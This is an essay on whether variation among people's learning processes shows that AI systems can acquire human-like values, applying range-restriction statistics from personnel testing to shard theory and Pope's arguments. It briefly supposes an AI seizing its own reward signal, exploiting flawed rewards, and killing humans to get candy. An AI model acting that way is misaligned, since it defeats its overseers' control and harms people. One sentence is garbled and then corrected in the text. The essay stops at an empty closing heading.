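# Range restriction: what human variation can show about the values of artificial learners

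## The argument from human variation

Range restriction, a term from statistics, means observing a variable over less of its spread than it has in the population one wants to describe. The problem arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems aims people can accept, because researchers there sometimes reason from how people acquire their values to how a machine might. People differ in brain structure, sensitivity to reward and speed of learning, yet most grow up with values that other people recognise. Some researchers take this as evidence that the process tolerates differences in the learning machinery, so that an AI system could come to have human-like values without closely copying a human brain. The usual objection is that humans make up a very small part of the range of possible learning systems.

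### How values form

Value formation is the process by which a learner acquires lasting preferences that guide its choices. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives an everyday example. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and seeing the smile activates the joker's reward circuitry, the largely innate brain systems that signal which experiences are reinforcing. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with this friend or the idea of telling the joke. After this happens enough times, the person has a lasting inclination to seek the friend's company, which becomes active when the friend is nearby.

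Two people could live through the same evening but have different learning processes. One might respond more strongly to smiles. The other might have a higher learning rate, so a single surprising outcome changes her expectations more. A system's learning process consists of its architecture, update rule, learning rate and source of reward. It does not include experience, which is the input to the process.

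An artificial learner (any trained AI system, from a language model to an agent that learns from reward alone) also has a learning process. Its architecture is typically a neural network, and its update rule is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in a direction that reduces the error on a sample of data. The developers choose the reward, if there is one. The human range is the set of learning processes that actual people have.

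The friend example illustrates shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. On this account, values are influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. Reward shapes the learner's thinking without becoming what the learner wants, so the person in the example comes to want the friend's company rather than activity in her own reward circuitry. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Quintin Pope discussed people who keep Oreos out of sight because they want to stay healthy. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes would gain nothing by hiding food from itself. The behaviour makes sense if thinking about health activates one influence, seeing an Oreo activates another, and the first steers the person away from situations that would activate the second.

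In Pope's view, genes produce most of these influences indirectly, by setting up how the brain learns. They provide a cortex with little behavioural content at birth, machinery that learns to predict incoming sensation, and fairly simple reward circuits for things like sweetness. If that is roughly right, a different learning process is an obvious place to look for different values, and the variation among people is a sort of natural experiment.

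### Why human learning rather than evolution

Pope came to this evidence through a dispute about evolution. Pessimists about alignment often cite natural selection as a warning. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry), yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone sets out to maximise copies of their own genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, treated this as the only known case of what happens when a process optimises hard for an exact target: the resulting minds pursue something else. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, pressed a related worry, the "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities suddenly become general, its alignment does not generalise similarly well, and many of its earlier alignment properties break.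 Pope replied in a comment and reworked the reply into a post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, in the sequence by Pope and colleagues. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

Pope starts by arguing that the story about evolution conflates two relationships. The first is how the fitness criterion led to human values, through evolution's effects on the brain. The second is how a particular person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings lead to that person's values. Once those three are fixed, evolution makes no further difference to the person's values, because it had its effect by shaping the brain. Alignment researchers want to know how an AI's learning process, reward function and training environment lead to its values. Pope gives five reasons for treating human learning as the better guide.

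Pope first argues that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, much as learning within a lifetime changes the brain's connections, whereas evolution changes genes, which specify the learning process that produces thought. Genomes also have far fewer parameters than a brain or even a present-day network, and experience with large networks suggests that parameter counts matter a good deal to how a system learns. Human learning also provides more evidence, since there are billions of people and the species evolved only once. Pope claims that the differences among people's brains, rewards and environments, though limited, cover more of the space of possible learning processes than a single evolutionary history does. Finally, researchers can measure human learning as it happens and even intervene in it,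 while much about the selection pressures on our ancestors remains guesswork.

The last reason seems to me-free eyes the most damaging to the evolutionary analogy.

*Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "The last reason does the most damage to the evolutionary analogy."*

Pope argues that evolution could not have produced people who value inclusive genetic fitness. Reward can only strengthen thoughts that a person has, and no ancestral human had the abstract concept of genetic fitness. Our ancestors therefore did not vary in their tendency to care about it, and selection cannot favour a trait that does not vary. So evolution's failure to instil this value is poor evidence about how hard it would be to instil a value that the learner can represent. People do come to value friends, dogs and sweets, which are easy to form concepts of.

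Pope said he would draw about 60% of his expectations from human learning, about 4% from evolution and about 36% from other sources, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and current results in machine learning. (In the comment, human learning had 66% and the other sources 30%.) He warned that he had not considered these numbers very deeply. In a later edit to the post, he wrote that he had since learned more about deep learning theory and about inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning system to one solution where its data would allow several. His weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards machine-learning results, so the 60% is not his settled view, but he gave no new figures. He continued to argue against the evolutionary analogy, including in an April 2023 post called *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

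Pope draws a fairly modest conclusion from the human evidence, which is that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up fond of dogs probably does not want a future without dogs, and Pope expects this would still be true if the person became much more powerful. He does not claim that people pursue reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that maximised the activity of their reward circuitry and killed a family member. Pope thinks this is fortunate, because a powerful AI that reliably pursued reward would most likely seize control of its own reward signal.

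### The inference in five premises

Pope did not write down in any one place all the steps needed to support the claim that an AI need not match human design. A reconstruction follows.

- P1: People's learning processes differ.
- P2: Their values are broadly alike.
- P3: So value formation is insensitive to those differences.
- P4: Artificial learners differ from people in the same respects, only further.
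- P5: The insensitivity holds over the larger differences.
- Conclusion: An artificial learner need not closely match human design to acquire human-like values.

Pope argues for P1 to P3. He told AXRP that people's brains differ in many respects and that human values are probably "pretty robust" to the learning process. A reader of his 2022 comment objected that reward circuitry and brain architecture hardly vary between people. Pope replied that people blind from birth still acquire human values, and concluded that value formation cannot be very sensitive to delicate parameters of the circuitry or the architecture.

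Pope also qualifies these premises. "Some humans are evil," he said in the interview, and a theory that ruled this out would be wrong about humans. He expects roughly half the variation in any behavioural trait to be genetic, with much of the genetic influence acting through reward circuitry. For example, a person whose circuits respond strongly to sugar is more likely to grow up liking sweets. This is a kind of sensitivity, so it conflicts with P3 unless P3 is about the size of the effect, which seems to be what Pope means. He wrote that slightly strengthening the circuits that reward contact with dogs produces someone who likes dogs a bit more, not someone who wants to fill the universe with tiny molecular dog faces.

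Even this milder form of P3 leaves the cause of the likeness open. Perhaps all people share some core of reward circuitry that produces most of it. P3 would then be true because their differences would matter little, but P5 could still fail for a machine without that core. Society could also be the cause. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others as the basic alignment challenge of human societies. If social arrangements are much of the reason people act this way, decent behaviour across a population is weaker evidence about what happens inside each learner.

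P4 and P5 are harder to attribute to Pope. He grants in his post that human learning occupies a tiny region in the space of possible minds, and that this "greatly limits" any conclusion about AI. P5 requires that tiny region to be representative of a much larger one, so he should not be credited with the whole argument. Others in the same discussions came closer to making it, reasoning that if one simple reward function can produce human values, many other functions probably can. But the simplicity of the function does not support that conclusion. A chess program's reward can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and swapping the two numbers trains the program to lose.

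When Pope does connect the human evidence to machines, he mostly argues that brains and artificial networks differ little. On AXRP he cited studies in which a linear transformation of a language model's internal activity predicts recordings from the brain's language areas, far better than the same method does with an untrained network. He also argued that noise pushes both brains and networks towards solutions that still work after small changes to their connections, though he admitted that he did not know what observations support the common view that the brain is noisy. If he is right, artificial learners lie nearer the human range than P4 suggests, and P5 has to extrapolate less far.

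One of Pope's arguments would support P5 more directly. He thinks that training data determine a network's inductive biases much more than architecture or optimiser do, and he suspects the same is true of brains. If so, differences in the learning process would matter little. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, replied that people and networks train on different data, so by this theory they should turn out quite different. Pope partly agreed, but answered that different kinds of data share surprising regularities. For example, models that learn only from text and models that learn only from images develop partly similar internal representations.

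His practical advice is also in some tension with the conclusion. He thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process as people. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible surface more exactly, but a painter who repaints the picture also reproduces things nobody thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Someone who follows this advice wants to imitate the human process, and robustness matters to them as a measure of how loose the imitation can be.

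### Better evidence than evolution, and how much better than nothing

Pope responds to the worry that human learning samples only a tiny region of the space by arguing that evolution samples even less of it. This is a fair reply to an opponent who relies on evolution, since anyone who dismisses human learning as too narrow a sample cannot consistently rely on a narrower one. But even if human learning is the wider sample, we may still learn very little from it about the space as a whole.

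The percentages have the same limitation, because they are shares of a total whose size Pope does not give. One way to see this is to measure evidence by *w*, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false). Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × e^*w*

Pope did not define his weights this way, and the values here are invented, but they keep his ratio of 60 to 4, or 15 to 1. If the conclusion starts at 50%, human evidence with a *w* of 1.5 would alone raise it to about 82%, while evolutionary evidence with a *w* of magnitude 0.1 would alone move it by about two and a half points. If both weights were ten times smaller, the ratio would still be 15 to 1, but the human evidence would raise the conclusion only to about 54%.

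Shares can also rise without new evidence. If Pope's argument about ancestral concepts persuaded someone to drop evolution altogether, human learning's share of the weight would rise from 60% to 62.5%, even though nobody had found out anything more about people.

Pope wins his argument with the pessimists, but there is a further gap between that result and the conclusion of the five premises. They disagreed about how a learner's values relate to the criterion it was trained on, and human learning may well show that this relation is fairly predictable. But a machine's values could follow just as predictably from its rewards and still not resemble any human's.

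## Range restriction in statistics

The last of the five premises implies that an effect that is weak in a narrow group will stay weak in a much wider one. Psychologists who test job applicants have long worried about this kind of inference, because they can usually measure job performance only among the applicants who were hired. Their methods show how an important cause can look almost irrelevant in a narrow sample, and what conclusions such a sample can still support.

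### The problem in personnel selection

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives the example of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test used in admission to American graduate programmes. A university wants to know how well GRE scores predict performance among all its applicants. But it has grades only for the students it admitted, whose scores are higher and closer together than those of the whole applicant pool. The correlation between scores and grades will usually be lower among these students than it would be among all applicants. Someone who looked only at the admitted students might therefore conclude that GRE scores barely predict grades.

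Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, describe the problem more generally as a situation where researchers want to know about one population but have a sample only from a restricted one. By this description, someone who wants to know about learning systems in general but has data only on people has the same problem as the university.

Karl Pearson identified the effect in 1903. During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces tested candidates for training as pilots, navigators and bombardiers. Many low scorers never entered training, so nobody could find out how they would have done, and the psychologists had to correct the correlations they calculated for the missing men. Robert Thorndike edited *Research Problems and Techniques*, the programme's report on its methods, and later set out three correction equations in *Personnel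 selection* (1949). Researchers still use the second, Case II, far more than the others. It applies when selection depends directly on the predictor, as when an employer hires strictly by test score.

*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) shows the effect with 5,000 simulated cases. The correlation between test scores and performance is .60 in the population. Among the half with the highest test scores, it is only .398, although performance depends on test scores in the same way.

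Restriction can also make the less important of two causes look more important. Dunbar and Linn consider two tests whose correlations with performance are .50 and .45 among all applicants. If an employer hires only the top 5% on the better test, the correlations among those hired are .21 for that test and .30 for the other. The better test now looks worse because the employer selected on it. Similarly, if human upbringings cover a larger share of what is possible than the learning processes in human brains do, upbringing will tend to look like the more important cause of people's values, even if it isn't.

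### The correction and a worked example

The Case II correction estimates what the correlation would be if the predictor varied as much as it does in the full population. Let *r* be the correlation in the restricted sample and *s* the spread (standard deviation) of the predictor there. Let *R* and *S* be the same quantities in the full population. Then:

*R* = (*rS*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*S*²/*s*²)

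The formula is easier to follow in terms of variance. In the restricted sample, the predictor explains a share *r*² of the variance in the outcome and leaves 1 − *r*² unexplained. If the predictor's spread grows by a factor of *S*/*s*, the variance it explains grows by the square of that factor, while the unexplained variance stays the same. So:

*R*² / (1 − *R*²) = (*S*/*s*)² × *r*² / (1 − *r*²)

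Solving this for *R* gives the correction.

Let *X* be one setting of the learning process, such as the learning rate, and let *Y* be a measure of the resulting values, such as how much the learner cares about strangers. Suppose *Y* equals *X* plus noise, so that the true slope is 1 and each unit of *X* adds one unit to *Y*. The noise has a spread of 1 and represents everything else that affects *Y*, including experience. Suppose also that *X* has a spread of 0.2 among people and 2 in some wide population of learning systems. All these numbers are invented.

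Among people, *X* contributes a variance of 0.2² = 0.04 and the noise contributes 1. The correlation is 0.196, so differences in the learning process account for about 4% of the variance in values. In the wide population, *X* contributes a variance of 4 and the noise still contributes 1. The correlation is 0.894, so differences in the learning process account for 80%. The correction converts the first result into the second by adjusting for the spread of *X*, which is ten times larger in the wide population. This raises the ratio of explained to unexplained variance a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 4.

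The first three premises of the argument from human variation hold in this example. People differ in *X*. Their values have a spread of 1.02, against 2.24 in the wide population, so they look broadly alike. A difference of one human standard deviation in *X* moves the outcome by 0.2, a fifth of the spread of the noise. But the fifth premise is false, because a learner whose *X* is two standard deviations from the average of the wide population ends up about 4 units away, far outside the usual human variation. The relation between *X* and *Y* is the same in both populations, which differ only in how much *X* varies.

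A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with values depending strongly on the learning process. It is also compatible with no dependence, because correcting for range restriction leaves a true correlation of zero at zero. The objection from range restriction removes a reason to expect values to be robust to changes in the learning process, but it is not by itself a reason to expect them to be sensitive.

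### The slope survives restriction

A restricted sample still gives the population slope on average if the relation is a straight line and selection depends only on the predictor, *X*. In a scatterplot, this kind of selection removes whole vertical strips of points and leaves the other strips intact, so the average outcome at each remaining value of *X* does not change.

The cost is precision. With a sample of *n* people and noise of spread σ, the standard error of the slope (its typical sampling error) is roughly:

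standard error = σ / (*s*√*n*)

In the worked example, the standard error of the slope is 0.5 with 100 people and 0.05 with 10,000. A study of 100 people that found the true slope of 1 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to about 2, so it could hardly distinguish no effect from one twice the true size. A sample of 100 learners from the wide population would give a standard error of 0.05, the same as a sample of 10,000 people. A study needs a hundred times as many cases for the same precision when the range is ten times narrower.

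Correcting the correlation does not recover the lost precision. With 100 people and an observed correlation of 0.196, the 95% interval for the human correlation runs from about 0 to 0.38. After correction for a tenfold difference in spread, it runs from about 0 to 0.97. Dunbar and Linn report results for milder restriction, where the population's spread is three times the sample's. With 100 cases and a corrected correlation of 0.5, correction roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.096 to 0.198. Researchers would need about 328 more cases to regain the precision of the uncorrected figure.

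Large human samples could in principle support the claim of robustness. Suppose 10,000 people gave an estimated slope of 0, with a standard error of 0.05. A true slope much above 0.1 would then be hard to believe. If the relation stayed linear, a slope of 0.1 would account for only about 4% of the variance even in the wide population. Such an estimate would be far better evidence than a weak correlation, because it would limit how large the effect per unit of *X* could plausibly be. Defenders of the argument from human variation should therefore look for precisely estimated slopes near zero, on a scale that also applies to machines.

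### What the correction assumes

Gross and Fleischman (1983) state in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the correction is exact if the outcome depends linearly on the predictor, with equal scatter around the line at every point, and selection depends on the predictor alone. Applying the correction also requires knowing *S*, which may be the hardest requirement to meet for learning systems.

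Personnel psychologists can measure *S* in real populations, but the corrected correlation still depends on which population they choose. Dunbar and Linn reanalyse data on Marine Corps trainees who were learning to keep financial records, using a version of the correction that handles several variables. The correlation between the trainees' clerical test scores and course grades was .20. The corrected value was .65 using the spread in a nationally representative sample of young Americans, and .57 when Dunbar and Linn adjusted that spread to exclude roughly the lowest-scoring fifth.

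No comparable reference population exists for learning systems. It might include every possible learning system, or only those that developers are likely to build, and either choice needs some rule for how much each system counts. The answer then depends heavily on the choice, as the worked example shows when *S* changes and the human data stay the same:

| Assumed spread of learning systems (*S*) | Corrected correlation | Share of variance explained |
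|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as people) | 0.196 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.894 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.981 | 96% |

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines how earlier analyses of hiring tests corrected for range restriction. Many lacked data on the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers borrowed a figure from other studies or inferred one from hiring rates. In one case they assumed that employers had hired 5% of applicants. Sackett and colleagues conclude that these methods often overcorrected. Their own average estimates of how well tests predict performance are .10 to .20 lower than the earlier ones. They advise against any correction without a trustworthy figure for the spread.

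That advice doesn't carry over easily to learning systems. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving correlations uncorrected because most of their studies tested existing employees, whom employers had selected by some other method. In such studies the right correction is usually below 10%, so an uncorrected figure is only slightly too low. For learning systems the restriction may be enormous, so the uncorrected human correlation could be badly wrong for the wider population, even though it describes people fairly.

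Another option is to show how the conclusion varies with the assumption, as the table does. Dunbar and Linn describe a survey method, due to the statistician Donald Rubin, that expresses beliefs about nonrespondents as probability distributions and shows how those beliefs affect the result. In their view, the method makes the effects of missing data explicit but cannot replace a random sample.

The correction can also be wrong when the data don't follow a straight line with equal scatter. Gross and Fleischman tested it on data from 913 schoolchildren. They built six data sets that each violated this condition, then simulated selecting between 20% and 90% of the children by various rules. They had every child's scores, so they could measure the correction's error. When selection did not depend on the predictor alone, the errors stayed within about 14% if they kept 90% of the children and within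 about 21% if they kept 80%. At 70%, some errors reached 37%.

The corrected value was still consistently closer to the truth than the uncorrected one in five of the six data sets. In the other, the line became steeper at higher scores while the scatter shrank, and the correction overshot so far that the uncorrected value was closer in almost every case. A researcher with only the selected children could not have seen the whole curve, so could not have known whether correcting would help.

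The range in the worked example is much more severely restricted than this. According to Dunbar and Linn, selecting only the top 5% on a test leaves 37% of the scores' original spread, whereas the people in the example have 10% of the spread of the wide population. Researchers can check whether the relation looks straight within the human range, but almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

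The condition about selection fails too, because humans were not selected from a pool of learning systems by their learning rates. People have similar brains largely because they share ancestors, and shared ancestry affects many features at once, including some that influence values in other ways. Dunbar and Linn show that selection on a third variable can distort even the slope. In their simulation, the third variable correlates .90 with the predictor and .60 with the outcome, and the slope falls from .596 in the full sample of 5,000 to .529 in the top half on that variable and .407 in the top tenth. So if whatever made human learning processes similar is also related to values, a slope measured among people may be wrong for other learners even when the underlying relation is a straight line.

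### Features that all people share

Some features of human learning do not vary among people. Every human brain consists of living cells and develops inside a body that needs food. Some parts of the reward circuitry may be universal too. The human spread of such a feature is zero, so *S*/*s* is undefined and the correction cannot be applied. Human data also cannot give a slope, because estimating one requires outcomes at different values of the feature, and all people share the same value. Pope's argument about genetic fitness relied on much the same point, since selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary.

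A shared feature may also change the effects of the features that do vary. Let *F* be 1 for every person and 0 for some artificial learner, and suppose that:

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cF* + *dXF* + noise

Here *c* is the direct effect of the shared feature, and *d* is how much it changes the effect of *X*. For people, *F* is always 1, so the equation becomes:

*Y* = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)*X* + noise

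Human data can give the two sums in brackets. No number of people will separate *a* from *c*, or *b* from *d*.

Suppose an enormous study of humans found an average outcome of 5 and a slope of exactly 0. At least two explanations would fit these data perfectly. One is that *a* is 5 and *b*, *c* and *d* are 0, so the learning process makes no difference and a machine without the shared feature would also end up at 5. Another is that *a* is 0, *c* is 5, *b* is 1 and *d* is −1, so the shared feature produces the whole average outcome and also cancels the effect of differences in *X*. A machine without it would average 0 when *X* is 0, and its values would change by one unit for every unit of *X*.

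This is the statistical form of the earlier worry about a shared core of reward circuitry. The more consistently people's values stay the same despite differences in *X*, the more that consistency needs explaining. If the cause is a feature everyone has, ordinary comparisons between people will not find it. A person who lacked the feature, or an experiment that removed it in an animal or a machine, would provide the comparison needed.

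### Extrapolation, selection on the outcome and measurement error

Range restriction is easy to confuse with other problems that affect the same data, such as extrapolation, which is prediction for cases outside the observed range. A university that corrects its GRE correlation extrapolates somewhat, because it has to assume that the line continues among applicants it rejected. But those applicants took the same test, so the university knows how many there were and what they scored. The corrected correlation describes a real pool of applicants that includes the students the university observed. A prediction about one artificial learner may have no such pool to describe. In the worked example, a learner at *X* = 4 is 20 human standard deviations from the human average.

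Sampling error alone makes such predictions poor. If the average of *X* among 100 people is 0, the standard error of the predicted average outcome is about 0.14 at *X* = 0.2, one human standard deviation from the centre, and about 2 at *X* = 4. With 10,000 people, the standard error at *X* = 4 falls to about 0.2, but only if the line stays straight that far, and a larger sample does not make that assumption any safer.

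Selection on the outcome means that cases enter the sample because of how they turned out. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, keeping the half with the best performance lowers the correlation from .60 to .412. Unlike selection on the predictor, selection on the outcome also flattens the slope. If a researcher drew learners from the wide population in the worked example but kept only those whose values fell within one unit of the average, the fitted slope would be about 0.26 instead of the true 1, and the learning process would look much less important than it is.

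The argument from human variation would go wrong in this way if it excluded people with very strange or cruel values as exceptions. Pope avoids this because he insists that a theory of human values must allow for evil people. It is less clear whether natural selection creates the same problem. Ancestors whose values led them to neglect food or their children presumably left fewer descendants, so the learning processes that survive are partly those that gave workable results. This history need not bias a slope measured among people today, who have had new experiences of their own, but it is a reason to doubt that human learning processes are a random sample of the possible ones, even of those near the human range.

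Measurement error is the difference between what researchers record and what they want to know. Army Air Forces psychologists wanted to judge bombardiers by how far their bombs fell from the target, but the same man's results varied widely from mission to mission, partly because accuracy depended as much on the pilot as on the bombardier. Across many estimates, the median reliability was .08, where reliability is roughly the correlation between one set of a man's missions and another. Random error of this kind in the outcome lowers the correlation and makes the slope less precise, but does not bias the slope.

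Random error in the predictor biases the slope, and the bias is worse in a narrow sample. Suppose an instrument measures *X* with an error whose spread is 0.2. The error hardly matters in the wide population, because about 99% of the variance in the readings reflects real differences. Among people, real differences and errors have the same spread, so only half the variance is real, and the fitted slope falls from 1 to 0.5. Le and Schmidt use a standard formula for this loss of reliability in restricted groups. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Weak associations between people's brains and their values may therefore understate the effect of the learning process even within the human range.

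Range restriction also interacts with measurement error. When an employer hires strictly by test score, applicants of modest ability get in only if their scores are lucky, while very able applicants can get in despite unlucky scores. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, true ability and error are unrelated among all applicants but have a correlation of −.47 among those hired. The usual way of estimating a test's reliability is then no longer valid, and the order in which researchers correct for restriction and measurement error matters.

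### Whether billions of people are billions of data points

Pope's argument also depends on the number of people. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he counts each of the billions of humans as "a different data point". How much such a large sample helps depends on what one wants to estimate.

Surveys often sample people in clusters, such as households or schools. Two pupils from the same school tend to resemble each other, so the second adds less information about the country than a pupil from another school would. If *n* members come from one cluster, the effective number of independent cases is:

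effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between members of the same cluster, which in the simplest model is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Every member counts in full if ρ is 0, while at a ρ of 1 the members are copies and count as a single case. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging over many members removes their individual differences, but what they all share remains, however many there are.

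We can treat each kind of learning system as a cluster, with humanity as one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.99, so 99% of the variance in values across all learning systems lies between kinds of system. When we estimate the average outcome over learning systems, eight billion people then count as about 1.01 independent cases. Ten people count as about 1.009, so they provide almost all the information that humanity could add to this estimate.

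On this question, Pope's contrast between billions of people and a single evolutionary history is much weaker, because humanity also amounts to roughly one observation. His other reasons for preferring human learning do not depend on the number of observations.

The figure of 0.99 is open to challenge. However many people there are, they count as at most 1/ρ cases, which is 2 if ρ is 0.5 and 10 if ρ is 0.1. Someone who thinks that values depend mainly on experience, and hardly on the kind of learner, should choose a low ρ. But the argument was supposed to settle whether the kind of learner matters, and ρ cannot be estimated from a single cluster. The formula also assumes that humanity was drawn at random from a list of learning systems, which it was not. The exact result should therefore not be taken seriously, but the calculation shows how a vast sample can contain very little information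 about a wider population.

Billions of people are much more useful for estimating a slope within the species, because whatever all humans share cancels out when researchers compare one person with another. In the worked example, perfect measurements of eight billion people would give the slope a standard error of about 0.00006. The error would be larger in real studies, partly because relatives and neighbours have similar brains and upbringings, so they are not fully independent cases either. Still, Pope is right that human lives provide an enormous amount of data on how people's values depend on their rewards and experiences.

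The slope may differ between kinds of learner, as in the example with the shared feature *F*. Humanity would then provide one very precise measurement of one kind's slope, and studying more people would not show how much slopes vary between kinds. A single learner of an unrelated kind would improve the estimate of the average slope across kinds more than additional people would. With ρ at 0.99, adding one such learner to a sample of all humanity would raise the effective number of cases from about 1.01 to about 2.01.

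## What it means for value formation to be robust

The third premise of the argument from human variation is that value formation is insensitive to differences in the learning process. This premise is too vague to test, because a process can tolerate small differences but break down under large ones, or preserve some features of the outcome while others change. A dispute between two alignment researchers shows why these details matter.

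### The dispute over designers' choices

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), by Charlie Steiner, an independent writer on value learning, considers how developers might use shard theory to train an AI. The AI first learns a model of its sensory data. Developers then train it with rewards on a carefully chosen series of tasks, hoping that it will come to want things that are good by human standards. Once the AI can reflect on its own training, it protects the values it has by then.

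Steiner first called the post "Shard theory alignment requires magic", using "magic" to mean steps nobody yet knows how to carry out. Developers have to choose the tasks and the reward signal, and they need the AI to become reflective at the right time. An AI that becomes reflective too early locks in simple goals nobody intended, and one that does so too late has already begun to exploit flaws in the reward.

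Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, replied in the comments that the plan might not need much more work, "because value formation really is that easy / robust". Steiner asked how anyone would learn that. Turner answered that he was not claiming to know it, only that the obvious ways of training an AI might succeed even if nobody had good grounds for confidence beforehand.

Steiner answered that a process is always robust to some particular distribution of perturbations. For the plan to be easy, value formation must be robust to the choices developers actually face, including those they make badly because they do not yet think about the problem in the right terms. He expected some choices to be unsafe and the chances of success to shrink exponentially as a result. For illustration, suppose developers make 20 independent choices, each with a 90% chance of being safe. All 20 will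 be safe only about 12% of the time.

Turner is right that value formation could be robust without anyone knowing it. But people who appeal to human variation are offering evidence, so they need an answer to Steiner's question. Steiner called the arguments from human values "suggestive" and saw no way to become confident without working out the unknown steps.

### A definition in three parts

Anyone who claims that value formation is robust has to specify which features of the learning process change, how far and in what combinations, and how finely to describe the outcome.

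Let *f*(*x*) be the response function, the relation that gives the resulting values for each setting *x* of the learning process, with experience held fixed. Let *x*₀ be a typical human setting. Value formation is robust if:

|*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *g*(*f*(*x*₀))| ≤ ε for every *x* in *P*

Here *P* is the set of learning processes we are considering, so it determines which features change, how far and in what combinations. The function *g* turns the resulting values into a score for whatever we want to compare, such as concern for strangers, and ε is the largest difference we would call small. Steiner refers to a distribution, which suggests a weaker version where the condition only has to hold for most settings, say 95%. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad the other 5% are.

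The choice of features matters because robustness to one kind of change does not imply robustness to another. People may end up with similar values despite different learning rates, but this would not tell us what happens when a developer replaces the update rule or the source of reward.

Several of Steiner's free parameters are not part of the learning process. He imagines teaching someone chess by having them repeatedly play Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and rewarding them for each piece they capture. The pupil learns to trade pieces but not to win. The same pupil might have become a better player by facing a series of weaker opponents. Since the response function holds experience fixed, developers would still have to choose the right training tasks even if the learning process made no difference.

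Combinations matter because features can interact. Suppose the outcome is *x*₁ × *x*₂, where both features are 0 for a typical person. Changing either feature alone has no effect, however large the change, but setting both to 2 gives an outcome of 4. If both are 0.2, the outcome is only 0.04. People differ in many features at once, but human data include mostly combinations of small differences. An artificial learner may differ greatly from people in many features at once.

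### Local and global robustness

Value formation is locally robust if small changes around the human average have little effect on the resulting values, and globally robust if the same is true over the whole range we care about. The argument from human variation needs to get from local robustness to something closer to global robustness.

Three simple response functions show the difficulty. Let *x* be the distance from the human average. As in the earlier worked example, the standard deviation of *x* is 0.2 among people and 2 in a wide population of learning systems.

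| Response function | Outcome at *x* = 0.2 | Outcome at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| *x*³ | 0.008 | 8 |
| Step from 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three functions have a slope of 0 at the human average and are still almost indistinguishable at one standard deviation, but they give very different results at *x* = 2. Only the first is globally robust, though the step function is too if we count a change of 1 as small.

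If we add the noise from the earlier example, with a spread of 1, and assume that *x* is normally distributed, the cubic function accounts for about 0.1% of the variance among people and 99.9% in the wide population. A large enough human study could detect the effect, because a straight line fitted to the data would have a slope of about 0.12. The study would correctly find that the effect is small among people, but its line would predict an outcome of 0.24 for a distant learner at *x* = 2, where the true value is 8, more than 30 times larger.

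The step function is harder to detect. The step is five standard deviations above the average, so only about 2,300 of eight billion people lie beyond it. A random sample of 10,000 people would almost certainly include none of them, and its results would look the same as if the function were zero everywhere. In the wide population, about 31% of learners lie beyond the step. To rule out such a step from ordinary human data, we would need an independent reason to believe the response function cannot change so abruptly.

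The difficulty also affects evidence of sensitivity. Suppose an outcome equals *x* up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for all higher values. People would differ noticeably in their values, and a straight line through the human data would predict an outcome of 2 at *x* = 2, four times the true figure. So even if ordinary differences in reward circuitry affect people's values, a very different reward system might not produce very different ones.

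Pope remarks that a *slightly* stronger reward for contact with dogs makes someone like dogs a bit more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the smallest error in a reward signal leads to monstrous values, but it does not cover a reward a hundred times stronger, or a learner whose only reward comes from dogs. The reader he was answering had objected that predictions about values do not hold across different reward functions, and his reply addressed a small adjustment to one of them.

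A small adjustment can have a large effect on what someone does. Suppose a woman likes both dogs and a quiet home, and will get a dog only if she likes dogs more. Her fondness for dogs may grow smoothly as the reward grows, but at some point a tiny increase changes her decision. Pope's remark may therefore be true of how much she likes dogs but not of whether she has one.

A commenter called rpglover64 raised a more alarming version of this under Turner's post *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. They could not rule out that strengthening an AI's desire for candy would, at some point, suddenly make it much keener on a plan to kill all humans and take their candy. Turner, one of shard theory's main proponents, agreed that behaviour may not be robust to every change in an AI's values. He expected sudden "phase changes" as the strength of those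 values varied, and considered them a key source of danger. He added that many changes do not cause such a shift, and that he wanted to understand which ones do.

### How finely to describe the outcome

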